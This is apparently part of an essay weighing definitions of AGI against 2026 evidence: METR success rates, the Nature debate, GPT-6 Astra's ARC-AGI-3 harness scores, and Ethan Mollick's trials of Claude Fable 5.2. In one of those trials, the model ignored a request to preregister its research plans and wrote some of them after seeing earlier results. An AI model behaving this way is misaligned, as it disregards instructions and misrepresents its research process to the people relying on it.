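| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The bottom row is not a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that failed 1 percent of the time would still complete 300 tasks without a failure about once in 20 tries. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2 percent of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

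### Choosing a success rate

A capability threshold is incomplete until it states a success rate, along with the tasks, comparison group and other settings it needs. "Can do a day's programming" might describe Opus 4.6 at 50 percent, but not at 80. The earlier condition for functional adequacy, e(t) ≤ ε(t), treats a system's error on a task as fixed. For a system whose results vary from one attempt to the next, the condition becomes

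P(e(t) ≤ ε(t)) ≥ q(t),

where q(t) is the success rate that task t requires.

That rate should depend on what a failure costs. If a success is worth V and a failure costs C, using the system is worthwhile on average when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(V + C).

Suppose someone asks an agent to sort copies of her holiday photographs into albums. A good result saves her time worth £10, and a bad one takes time worth £2 to notice and delete. She should use the agent if it succeeds more than about 17 percent of the time, so an agent with a 50 percent success rate is well worth using.

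Suppose a hospital asks an agent to update the software that calculates chemotherapy doses. A correct update saves £5,000, but an unnoticed mistake could kill a patient, which the hospital counts as a £5 million loss. The agent would have to succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time, a rate too high for METR's tasks to measure. If a pharmacist checks every dose by hand, a mistake is less likely to reach a patient, so the hospital can accept a lower success rate from the agent. The threshold then applies to the agent and the pharmacist together.

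## Whether the AI systems of 2026 cross the threshold

By 2026, people who had read the same test results could disagree about whether AGI had already arrived. Some disagreements were about facts, such as whether a system could handle problems unlike any it had encountered. Others were about where to set the threshold, which more test results would not settle.

### The case that AGI is here

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth (ability in many subjects) and depth (strong performance in each).

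Chen and colleagues don't require an AGI to be perfect or to master everything. Chen told Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, that people often imagine an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, which no human can do. A system also doesn't have to think like humans or surpass them.

The evidence comes in three tiers. The first covers literacy and ordinary conversation. Another San Diego team reported a Turing test in 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second tier covers expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues think the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

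Chen and colleagues reason by inference to the best explanation. As in the argument for Turing's test, they treat understanding as the most likely cause of sensible conversation and solved problems. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article, the philosophy blog Daily Nous says they want to judge machines by the same standard as people. They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

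Critics say language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. This test is sensible but harder to pass than "only" suggests, as the example of the warehouse robot and the burnt-out bulb showed. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, also noted that the reply doesn't address Searle's argument, since his Chinese room could answer such questions too.

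On hallucinations, Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Another reader replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of her answer might be wrong, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. "Unpredictable" is probably too strong, but how well a system can identify its likely errors is a factual question that matters to anyone relying on its answers.

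Another objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. The reply is that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is just as good as one who needed one. That reply works if the threshold is attained skill. But Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which makes the slower learner less intelligent, so the two sides are using different thresholds.

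The article is weaker where it argues that general intelligence doesn't require certain human abilities. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is anthropocentric, since people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent. Daniel Story objected that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks a human can do, and some of those involve moving about. Chen and colleagues also compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when asked a question. Will Conner replied that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison doesn't rule this out. Explicitly limiting the definition to tasks that a person can do through text, on request, would answer both objections, but it would also make "almost all cognitive tasks" a narrower claim.

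### What good answers are evidence of

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the inference. He says the definition is circular because "cognitive" tasks usually means tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would not distinguish it from pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards skill in mathematics or language as only a consequence of that capacity, just as water's clarity is a consequence of its chemistry.

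These are fair objections to a theory of what intelligence is, but they apply less to a capability threshold, because an examiner can list the tasks without calling them cognitive.

Feser also denies that there is anything to infer. He compares programs to Penn and Teller's tricks, which everyone knows are sleight of hand rather than magic, however convincing they look. Programs, he says, respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better programs are only better imitations. But unlike the claim that sleight of hand isn't magic, the claim that computation can't produce understanding is disputed. Nerve cells respond to physical signals too, so Feser needs a further reason to treat brains differently. He refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the longer argument.

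Readers of his blog asked whether his view implies there is anything a computer will never do, but his post doesn't name anything. He says people can often get programs to make mistakes, but he allows that more data might fix this. A system could then reach any capability threshold and still, in his view, have no intelligence.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but thinks Chen and colleagues have left out some of the evidence. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but someone who knew that many people were making convincing fake fruit would have to look harder. Maudlin thinks that knowing how engineers built a language model should make us more careful in the same way.

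Probability theory supports him up to a point. Evidence multiplies the odds that a system understands by

P(good answers | it understands) / P(good answers | it doesn't).

Suppose a student who understands physics has a 90 percent chance of passing an exam, while one who doesn't has one chance in 1,000. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands physics by 900. If the student may have seen the answers beforehand, and would pass half the time even without understanding physics, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.8. Language models have read a large part of the internet, so correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that they understand a subject, and correct answers to unfamiliar questions are stronger evidence.

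Maudlin wouldn't accept any result by itself as enough to show intelligence, because a look-up table like Block's could give the same output. He told another reader that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Several commenters in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought unfamiliar questions would reveal the models' limits, because models only interpolate between examples they have seen and can't extrapolate beyond them. One replied that this distinction is hard to apply when examples have many features. Suppose a system has seen 999 examples, each described by one number. A new example falls outside their range only if it is the largest or smallest of the thousand,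 which happens 0.2 percent of the time. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that every feature falls within the range already seen is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5 percent. With 5,000 features, it is less than one in 20,000. Almost every new example then counts as extrapolation, so the claim that models can't extrapolate is either false or needs to be stated more carefully. It's more useful to ask which kinds of new problem a system can solve.

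Some philosophers reject the yes-or-no question. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities, so an AI system may cross the threshold in one sense but not in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any person's.

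### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide AGI was created "about this time" and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, posted that "AGI has arrived".

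Neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a few days later. The society, a research association, compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. For some, including the Turing test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI, but it did not count missing tests as failed ones.

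Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company credited the proof to a more capable internal model and said Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If one model is best at proofs and another at office work, their maker may not have a single system that is good at both.

Some of the doubts were factual. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can look for such things, but finding one would not refute Chen and colleagues, who don't require a system to do everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although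 he also said it was "sort of" here.

### One model, two scores

The result that attracted the most attention came from the third set of ARC puzzles. Each puzzle is a small game with no instructions, so a player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so training on internet text should help very little. The games are close to the unfamiliar questions that Maudlin's argument requires.

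The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level that a player completes is

min(1, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more. If h is 10, an AI that takes 100 actions scores 1 percent, and one that takes 15 scores 44 percent. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary player would score 100. Most of the ten would score less.

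In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 percent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for Astra, at different settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game and carries out the model's moves. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. The adapter also preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

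The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point in its title, since both numbers came from the same model with some harness around it. Astra's adapter also matters less than a harness with tips for the games would, because it preserves reasoning of any kind. Earlier in the year, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a harness hand-made for one game, and it scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

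The standard harness score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players keep their train of thought between moves. The same disagreement came up over *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory. *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the zero unsurprising because the test had switched off external tools. Both disputes are about what counts as part of the system, and therefore about how the threshold is defined.

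The squared formula also makes it hard to tell how much worse Astra played without the adapter. A score of 62.7 percent could mean that it took only about 26 percent more actions than the baseline on every level, or that it played almost two-thirds of the levels perfectly and failed the rest. R&D World reports that with the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels it completed.

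ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. This is good evidence that a language model can now work out new principles on the spot, which Beckmann and Queloz had described as difficult. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, also found it impressive (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

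ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can learn the exact rules and rely on them, whereas someone running a business has to work with approximate rules that keep changing.

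### Office work and ten hard tasks

Astra did less well at ordinary computer work. OpenAI's own figures, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, were:

- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer;
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks;
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps.

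OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy, and a company whose software handled only 41 percent of such processes correctly would need someone to find and redo the rest. But these scores include no comparison with office workers, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms them. OpenAI has its own test, GDPval, that compares AI with professionals at paid tasks, but as of late October the company had reported no result for Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes. Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is therefore a factual question that nobody has publicly answered.

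Marcus prefers a test with a numerical threshold. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Three others are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system must complete at least one of these three to reach eight, which almost no human could do.

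On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The closest to being met may be turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this kind of work on the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires an AI to handle arbitrary proofs from the literature, and one proof is little evidence that Astra can do that.

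*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, complains that several of Marcus's tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that critics keep changing their standards. The second complaint is unfair to Marcus, who fixed his tasks in 2024. The first is reasonable, because passing would be strong evidence of generality, but a system that failed might still match ordinary people. Forrester bases its own verdict on learning, collaboration and building tools. Its analysts concede that Astra retains what it learns only for a session and collaborates unreliably. Someone who thinks an AGI must remember last week's work could accept all of Forrester's observations and still conclude that Astra is not an AGI.

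### Jagged AGI

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He concluded that the model "almost" meets this definition, and he calls this jagged AGI. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, so its threshold is lower than the charter's.

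Mollick gave the model large, loosely described tasks. It turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console on the first try, apparently with no public instructions to follow. When he asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the service's first issues. Such a plan from a team of MBA students would have impressed Mollick. The model estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 percent, and he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

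It also wrote a research paper on the cost of registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same amount when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

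In another task, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick complained. He thinks the remaining gaps are mostly in taste and judgement, whereas earlier models made simple errors. A system like this may do months of work in an afternoon and still need a person to identify such problems.

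These are one person's informal trials, and he didn't give human experts the same tasks. He also admits that no human has fully checked the research paper. A factual dispute remains about how often the model falls short and whether experts would do better. Even if that were settled, people could disagree about whether a model that needs an editor is as good as an expert, since many experts have editors.

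### Definition by definition

The table below gives a verdict under each standard for the strongest system with relevant published results. The last column shows whether more evidence could settle the dispute or people are using different thresholds.

| Standard | Evidence | Met? | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks, imperfectly | Expert-level results in several fields | Yes, in their judgement | Line |
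| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work, with high autonomy | 41 to 73 percent on computer and office tests, no GDPval result | Not tested | Facts |
| *Levels of AGI*: median skilled adult | No full comparison with skilled adults | Not tested | Facts |
| Human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties | Good tests missing for several faculties | Not tested | Facts |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100 points | 57 for GPT-5, no later score by August 2026 | No for GPT-5, newer models not tested | Both |
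| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | 99.9 percent, in closed games | Not tested more widely | Facts |
| Thomas: unbounded growth of explanatory knowledge | No decisive test exists | Not tested | Line |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | None by September 2026, according to Marcus | No | Line |
| Mollick: most experts at most computer tasks | Weak judgement in long projects | Almost | Both |
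| Feser: grasping concepts and reasoning with them | No behaviour would be enough | No, in his judgement | Line |

Superintelligence is easier to judge, and the systems of 2026 fall short of it. Good, Bostrom and the AI Futures Project all require a system to be far better than people at virtually everything. Astra's 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, may be superhuman, but that is only one field, and Mollick still found important areas where Fable 5.2 fell well behind people. Google DeepMind's standard, which is to outdo large groups of experts, is too expensive to test directly, but a direct test is unnecessary. A well-coordinated group can do at least as well as its best member, so a system that loses to individual experts at many tasks would also lose to the group. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between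 AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, which is a reason to prefer the group as the comparison. Whether the threshold is set at one expert or thousands will affect the verdict only when a system can beat the individual experts.
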